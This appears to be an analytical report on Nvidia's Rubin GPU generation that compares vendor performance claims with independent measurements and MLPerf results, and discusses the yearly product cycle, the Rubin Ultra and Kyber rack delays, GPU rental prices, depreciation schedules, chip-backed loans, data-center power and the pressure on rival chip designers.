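The first published measurement of Rubin was CoreWeave's, which showed a tenfold gain in output per megawatt. CoreWeave is not a neutral tester, because Nvidia is both its shareholder and its supplier. Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's data, which they had not verified, with their own measurements of Blackwell.

They found that the tenfold figure depends heavily on the age of the Blackwell software. CoreWeave had compared Rubin with a Blackwell rack as it performed in 2025, and engineers had since made the same hardware much faster. The gain also depends on how quickly each user receives an answer.

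| Tokens per second for each user | Output per megawatt, compared with Blackwell Ultra in July 2026 | Output per megawatt, compared with original Blackwell in 2025 | Cost per token, compared with original Blackwell in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low speeds | About 2 times | Under 3 times | Just over 2 times lower |
| 150 | Between 2 and 4 times | About 10 times | Nearly 8 times lower |
| 200 | About 4 times | About 6 times | 5 times lower |
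| 300 | 5.4 times | Blackwell cannot reach this speed | Blackwell cannot reach this speed |

Blackwell Ultra can barely run at 300 tokens per second, so Rubin's 5.4-fold gain at that speed is less impressive than it looks. At 350, only Rubin works. A company selling very fast answers therefore gains far more from Rubin than one that serves many users at moderate speed.

Cost falls by less than output per megawatt rises, because Rubin is more expensive to own. Ibarra and colleagues estimate the full cost at $3.57 per GPU-hour, compared with $1.84 for the original Blackwell:

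required gain in tokens per GPU = 10 × 3.57 ÷ 1.84 = 19.4

To cut the cost per token tenfold, a Rubin GPU must therefore produce more than 19 times as many tokens as an original Blackwell GPU. CoreWeave's data do not show a gain that large at any speed. Rubin's tokens cost about a third less than those from the original Blackwell with July 2026 software at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and about two-thirds less at 200 to 250.

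Nvidia's CES claim was for a different model with much longer inputs and outputs, so these results do not refute it. CoreWeave used the older DeepSeek-R1 with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin's faster memory to help more with larger models and longer tasks. CoreWeave also calls its result a starting point, because its first Blackwell racks improved substantially in the months after installation.

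Rubin's sparse mode, which appears to be the basis of the 50 petaflops quoted at CES, could raise the figures further. This mode discards two of every four values in some calculations while a model is running. CoreWeave's test does not seem to have used it, and Nvidia has published no data on how much it reduces accuracy.

MLPerf, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a better check because all companies follow the same rules. Companies run the tests themselves, but other participants can review the results. In the September 2026 round for running models, Rubin delivered up to 3.7 times the throughput of the Blackwell Ultra rack, according to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), from the Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu, reported a gain of only 95%.

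The two figures probably come from different tests, since "up to" refers to Nvidia's best result. Nvidia lists DeepSeek-R1 results of 1,183,327 tokens per second on 72 Rubin GPUs and 2,705,130 on 288 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Per GPU, that is about 16,400 for Rubin and 9,400 for Blackwell Ultra, making Rubin about 1.75 times as fast. This is in line with the twofold gain Ibarra and colleagues found at low speeds.

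Nvidia reports much larger gains for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. In August it reported a thirtyfold gain for Rubin over Blackwell Ultra at 160 tokens per second per user on SemiAnalysis's AgentX test. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the measurement when Nvidia published it. In November, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reported a more than tenfold gain in output per watt on MLPerf Endpoints, MLCommons' test for agents. This is the strongest support so far for the size of the January claim, although it measures electricity use rather than cost.

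For training, Nvidia (2026) reported up to twice the performance of Blackwell Ultra in MLPerf's November round. Its CES claim used the original Blackwell as the baseline, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. In an earlier round, Blackwell Ultra had trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as the original. Multiplying the two MLPerf results gives a gain of up to 3.2 times, fairly close to the fourfold gain implied by the CES claim. However, the two results may come from different models, and MLPerf's training runs are far smaller than the one in Nvidia's projection.

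## A faster hardware cycle and what it costs

Whether Nvidia has kept to the "one-year rhythm" Huang promised in June 2024 depends on what counts as a new product. Volta, Ampere, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin are new designs, and engineers have to tune their software for each one. In between, Nvidia sells upgrades such as Blackwell Ultra, which keep the existing design and add memory, speed or both.

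### How much faster the cycle has become

| Product | Kind | First volume shipments | Months after the previous new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta V100 | New design | September 2017 | |
| V100 with 32 GB | Upgrade | April 2018 | 7 |
| Ampere A100 | New design | May 2020 | 32 |
| A100 with 80 GB | Upgrade | January 2021 | 8 |
| Hopper H100 | New design | October 2022 | 29 |
| Hopper H200 | Upgrade | July 2024 | 21 |
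| Blackwell | New design | December 2024 | 26 |
| Blackwell Ultra | Upgrade | August 2025 | 8 |
| Rubin | New design | September 2026 | 21 |

These dates are approximate because Nvidia usually discloses only the quarter in which large shipments began. The wait between new designs has fallen by about a third, from 32 months to 21, but it is still much longer than a year. Nvidia launches something every year by alternating new designs with upgrades. It upgraded older designs too, selling Volta and Ampere chips with twice the memory within eight months of the originals.

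Nvidia lost about three months in 2024 to the fault in Blackwell's masks. Without that delay, the last two waits would have been about 23 and 24 months, so the cycle would not have sped up between Blackwell and Rubin.

The change is bigger for a buyer who always wants Nvidia's fastest chip. The H100 was the fastest for 21 months, the H200 for five, the original Blackwell for eight and Blackwell Ultra for 13.

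Nvidia's January press release, which insideHPC quotes, refers to an "annual cadence of delivering a new generation of AI supercomputers". insideHPC considers Nvidia unusual in not worrying that a new product will reduce sales of the current one. According to Bajarin, Nvidia justifies yearly releases to buyers mainly by the falling cost of running models. At CES, managers told analysts that Rubin would cut the cost per token sevenfold at equal response speed, less than the "up to 10x" in the press release. Huang also argued that customers with a fixed supply of electricity should want the most tokens per watt, which gives them a reason to replace machines that still work.

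AMD announced its own yearly schedule at Computex in June 2024, within a day of Huang's speech. It has since launched the MI325X, the MI350 series and the MI455X, and it plans the MI500 series for 2027. AMD also mixes new designs with upgrades. For example, the MI325X was essentially an MI300X with more and faster memory. Google has sped up too, announcing four TPU systems in 2026.

### Plans for Rubin Ultra and Feynman

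In March 2025 Nvidia scheduled Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027 and the next design, Feynman, for 2028. Each Rubin Ultra package was to hold four large computing chips, twice as many as a Rubin package. Nvidia also planned a new rack for it, called Kyber, with 144 packages instead of 72.

Both parts of the Rubin Ultra plan ran into trouble in the summer of 2026. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, relayed a report that Nvidia had dropped the four-die package over manufacturing concerns. Days later, SemiAnalysis said the Kyber rack would be delayed by more than 12 months, to 2028. *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (The News International, 2026) notes that Huang had shown the rack on stage at GTC only about three months earlier.

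The problem with Kyber was its midplane, a large circuit board that connects the trays inside the rack. The board was too difficult to make, according to TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026), which cites CNBC. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) reports that Nvidia also prepared a stopgap but dropped it after customers objected.

Nvidia responded that its roadmap had not changed. In *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026), Huang promised large quantities of the current platform but did not address the Kyber delay. In November, Nvidia repeated that its roadmap was "on track".

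Nvidia's statements and SemiAnalysis's report could both be true. If Nvidia ships a smaller Rubin Ultra in 2027 in the rack it already makes, it will keep the name and the date but deliver less than it described in 2025. Kyber would then arrive in the year planned for Feynman, and Nvidia might have to introduce a new chip design and a new rack at the same time. That proved difficult with Blackwell, the first Nvidia generation built around a 72-GPU rack.

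### When an old machine stops being worth running

The day after Huang's speech at CES, Hoffman wrote that the faster arrival of new chips would add to anxiety about the "residual value" of old ones, meaning what they can still earn or sell for. She said CoreWeave's entire business model depended on this value.

An owner has already paid for an old machine and cannot get that money back by switching it off. It is therefore worth running as long as

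tokens per hour × price per token > running cost per hour

Suppose a hypothetical machine earns $3.00 an hour and costs $0.60 an hour to run. If a new generation halves the price of tokens, the old machine earns $1.50 and still makes $0.90 an hour after running costs. It breaks even if the price falls fivefold. If the price falls tenfold, it earns $0.30 and loses $0.30 an hour, so the owner should switch it off.

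Blackwell can keep some of its value despite Nvidia's claim of a tenfold cut in cost. A company with Rubin racks lowers its prices only as far as competition forces it to, and in a shortage it can keep most of the saving. The measured cut in cost was also much smaller than tenfold for many uses. If engineers double the old machine's output through software updates, it earns $0.60 an hour after a tenfold fall in price and breaks even.

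The calculation changes when the owner has run out of electricity or space. Suppose a new machine in the old one's place would earn $9.00 an hour, cost $0.60 an hour to run and add $4.50 an hour in purchase cost. It would make $3.90 an hour, against $2.40 for the old machine before any fall in prices. An owner with enough electricity and space should run both, but an owner without them should replace the old machine even though it still makes money. Old machines therefore stay in use longer when chips are scarce, and are replaced sooner when electricity is.

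### Rents for Hopper and Blackwell

Rental prices are the best public evidence of what older chips can earn. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) collects them for the H100, and *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives two figures for October.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | More than $8 | Market rate |
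| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| 14 September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Actual transactions |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Advertised, median of 36 listings |

Spot prices require no long commitment and are normally higher than contract prices, so the rows are not all comparable. The two contract prices can be compared, and they rose 38% in five months, with Huang presenting Rubin in the middle of that period. Customers who signed one-year contracts in March 2026 knew that Rubin would arrive before their contracts ended, but they still paid more than October's customers had for the H100, which is two generations older than Rubin. So the early announcement did not push down the value of old chips as Hoffman feared. Rubin's first large shipments don't seem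 to have done so either, since the H100's price barely moved between September and October and rose again in late November.

The reason was the shortage. Customers who could not get Blackwell rented whatever was available. According to Zeoli, cloud companies had no H100s left to rent on demand, and CoreWeave reported rising prices for the A100, H100 and H200 in the same quarter.

Blackwell rents for much more than the H100. On 28 November 2026, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the original Blackwell GPU at $9.52 an hour and Blackwell Ultra at $10.85. These are "implied" prices, so they may not be comparable with the H100's transaction price. At these prices, Blackwell Ultra cost only 14% more than the original, although it does 50% more dense four-bit arithmetic, possibly because both chips read their memory at the same speed, which often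 limits how fast a model can generate an answer.

The A100 has the longest record of the chips still in wide use. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for it in 2020, and by September 2026 it rented for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Zeoli estimates that it costs $0.40 an hour to run, nearly all of it for space in a data center, so after six years it still rented for two and a half to four times its running cost. In August, CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that runs to 2029.

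Chips rarely wear out before that. Meta's engineers recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s, and critics used the GPU and memory faults among them to calculate a failure rate of 9% a year. But most of these faults need only a restart. Zeoli calculates that a research cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements, but even if it were several times higher, most of the chips would still work after six years.

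A chip usually goes out of use because its owner retires it or new software stops supporting it. Nvidia dropped Volta from new versions of CUDA in August 2025, eight years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft retired the Volta-based V100s in its cloud the next month.

### Useful life in company accounts

A company that buys a machine does not count the whole price as a cost in the first year. It spreads the price over the machine's useful life, the number of years it expects to use it. Nearly all companies that own AI chips do this in equal amounts:

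yearly depreciation = purchase price ÷ useful life in years

A $100 machine depreciates by $16.70 a year over six years or $25 a year over four. If it brings in $40 a year after running costs, its owner reports a yearly profit of $23.30 on the six-year schedule and $15 on the four-year one. On the four-year schedule, there is no depreciation in years five and six, so total profit over six years is the same.

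The largest owners of AI chips used these figures in their accounts for 2025:

| Company | Useful life of servers | Most recent change | Yearly cost of a $100 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | Up from 4 in 2023 | $16.70 |
| Microsoft | Up to 6 years | Up from 4 in 2022 | $16.70 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Up from 5 in January 2025 | $18.20 |
| Amazon | 5 years for some servers, 6 for others | Some down from 6 in January 2025 | $20 or $16.70 |
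| CoreWeave | 6 years | Up from 5 in 2023 | $16.70 |

Amazon shortened the estimated useful life of some servers, saying that technology was developing faster, especially in AI. It expected the change to cut its 2025 operating profit by about $700 million. In the same month, Meta lengthened its estimate for its servers and expected this to reduce its 2025 depreciation by $2.9 billion. The companies changed their estimates in opposite directions even though they used much the same hardware, with both buying Nvidia's chips and designing their own.

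### Michael Burry's criticism

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, argued in November 2025 that these useful lives are too long. He thought companies should not be extending them for chips with a product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that the largest technology companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*).

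If a $100 machine lasts three years, a company should record about $33 of its cost each year. If the company spreads the cost over six years instead, it records about $17 too little in each of the first three years and has to make up the difference later. As long as it buys more machines each year than the year before, the understated cost of the new machines exceeds the extra cost it records for the old ones.

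But chips can stay useful after Nvidia releases better ones. Nvidia replaced the A100 as its best chip in 2022, and customers were still renting A100s four years later. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, used rental prices for older chips to argue that Burry was wrong. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

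Zeoli's figures for the H100 allow a rough test of a six-year depreciation period. He assumes that a company paid $40,000 for the chip and its share of the surrounding equipment in late 2023, and that it rents the chip out for 6,132 hours a year. After three years, its book value is $20,000. To be worth that much to an owner who wants a 10% yearly return, the chip has to rent for about $1.70 an hour over the remaining three years. At $2.35 an hour it is worth almost $30,000, so six years looks cautious.

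The H100's contract price was $1.70 in October 2025, the month before Burry published his estimate. His worry was reasonable at the time, but prices have risen since, which has weakened it. It could become stronger again if the shortage ends. The A100 is also an imperfect guide to chips bought in 2026, because its owners had 29 months before the next design arrived, and the shortage has propped up its rental price since then.

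Rajgopal finds neither side's evidence sufficient. He argues that old chips can still work even if a company's depreciation is wrong, and that correct depreciation wouldn't show that the chips had earned a good return. He tried to reconstruct Meta's fleet from public information, and wants companies to disclose enough detail for investors to check depreciation and returns separately.

Zeoli's own objection is to the timing of depreciation charges. By his estimate, the H100 in his example earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year but will earn only about $12,000 a year by its fourth. Depreciation stays at $6,667 a year, so reported annual profit falls from $25,800 to $5,300 although nothing has gone wrong with the chip. He prefers sum-of-years-digits, a standard accounting method that would charge $11,400 in the first year and $1,900 in the sixth.

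That method does not match the income as closely as he suggests. Depreciation would be 35% of the chip's income in the first year, more than half in the second and only 16% in the sixth, because the method assumes a steady decline, but H100 rents stopped falling. His general point about growth still holds. The four largest buyers planned to invest about $670 billion in 2026, up from $380 billion in 2025, so most of their chips are new and in their best-earning years. In Zeoli's model, depreciation is 31% of income when the number of chips grows 50% a year, and 40% when it doesn't grow. If these companies stop expanding, their profit margins on AI chips could drop by about nine percentage points, even if every chip lasts six years.

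### Loans secured on chips

Companies such as CoreWeave borrow money to buy GPUs, using the GPUs and their customer contracts as collateral. If the borrower defaults, the lender gets machines that may be losing value quickly, so a faster hardware cycle should make lenders more careful.

| Borrowing | What mainly stands behind it | Interest or yield |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, $8.5 billion loan | A contract with Meta | 7% |
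| CoreWeave, $4.3 billion loan | A contract with Meta | At least 7.6% |
| SpaceX, equipment lease of up to $51.3 billion | SpaceX's own credit | 8.28% |
| CoreWeave, $1.25 billion of bonds due in 2032 | CoreWeave alone | About 16% |

*CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (金融界, 2026) gives the figures for the $4.3 billion loan and the bonds, and *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the other two. CoreWeave pays less than half as much to borrow when Meta's contract backs the debt. All three big rating agencies rate CoreWeave below investment grade, yet the new loan is investment grade. *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that investors placed orders for more than $8 billion of the loan. They are lending mainly on Meta's promise to pay, so the resale value of a GPU matters to them only if Meta's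 payments stop or end too soon.

CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan of August 2026 may outlast the customer payments meant to repay it. Zeoli writes that borrowers repay GPU loans within the customer's contract. But this loan runs for about five years, while the contracts behind it average about three, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). CoreWeave must find new customers for the last two years, by which time Nvidia plans to be selling Feynman.

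The loan covers 70% of the cost of the GPUs. Suppose CoreWeave repays it in equal parts over the five years. When a three-year contract ends, it still owes $28 for every $100 of equipment. If the equipment earns what Zeoli expects of an older H100, it brings in $60 over the last two years, which easily covers the debt. If rents fall by half, it brings in only about $24. Lenders could claim the difference from CoreWeave, which has guaranteed the loan, but CoreWeave would have to pay when its other old chips were also earning less.

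Higher interest rates add to the pressure. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* connects the Federal Reserve's 2026 rate increase to new scrutiny of how companies finance AI chips. CoreWeave pays 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate on its $4.3 billion loan, so its payments rise with the benchmark unless it has bought protection against rate increases. 金融界 reports that CoreWeave had already raised $29 billion from debt markets in 2026.

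### Power, cooling and suppliers

A data center often takes two years or more to build and lasts much longer than the chips in it, so its designers have to plan for hardware that doesn't exist yet.

The power each rack needs has risen quickly. Four eight-GPU Hopper servers in one rack use about 40 kilowatts, and fans can cool them. The original Blackwell rack uses about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Nvidia's figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs per 100 megawatts works out to 180 kilowatts for each group of 72, including a share of the site's other equipment. Nvidia announced in March 2025 that Kyber would use 600 kilowatts per rack.

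A hall with 18 megawatts could, in principle, run 450 Hopper racks or 100 Rubin racks. But if its builders laid cables for only 40 kilowatts at each rack position and installed no water pipes, it would need major rebuilding to run Rubin racks. Owners of older halls like this often cannot replace Hopper with Nvidia's newest racks, which is another reason to keep Hopper in use.

Nvidia has made the move from Blackwell to Rubin easier by keeping the same basic rack design. Kyber would be a much bigger change. Its delay gives builders who prepared for today's racks another year of use from their plans, but those who paid for 600-kilowatt positions may have to leave part of that capacity idle. Customers may have objected to a stopgap because they would have had to prepare a building for a design that Nvidia intended to replace a year later.

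Memory makers reportedly had to redesign their HBM4 for Rubin. With a yearly schedule, they also have less time to recover the cost of one version before they must develop the next.

Nvidia takes on some of its suppliers' risk by promising to buy parts well in advance. Shilov reports that its commitments had reached $390 billion by November 2026, more than three times its revenue in the latest quarter, and that a broader count of promises to suppliers and customers came to $540 billion. If demand fell or a new product was late, Nvidia might have to pay for parts it didn't need. Shilov adds that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next financial year, so buyers may also pay for part of the faster cycle.

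### What a shorter cycle does to rival designers

A rival's chip competes with whatever Nvidia is selling when the chip is ready. Given the usual development time, a team that set out in late 2024 to beat Blackwell would probably have finished after Rubin went on sale.

A shorter cycle also raises the design cost per chip. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a design and makes 100,000 chips a year. The design adds $5,000 to the cost of each chip if it stays competitive for two years, and $10,000 if it lasts only one. A company that spends $5 billion on a design but makes 5 million chips a year pays only $1,000 per chip, even if it replaces the design every year.

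So a fast cycle favors the company with the most sales, which may be one reason Nvidia wants it. insideHPC wrote that Nvidia's pace had put "enormous pressure on competitors". In 2026, however, AMD still shipped its first rack-scale system within weeks of Rubin, and Google reduced its design costs by modifying existing TPUs. Nvidia's lead in sales also doesn't protect it if a circuit board is too hard to make. If Kyber is a year late, Nvidia's competitors will have an extra year to catch up with a rack design that it has been selling since 2024.
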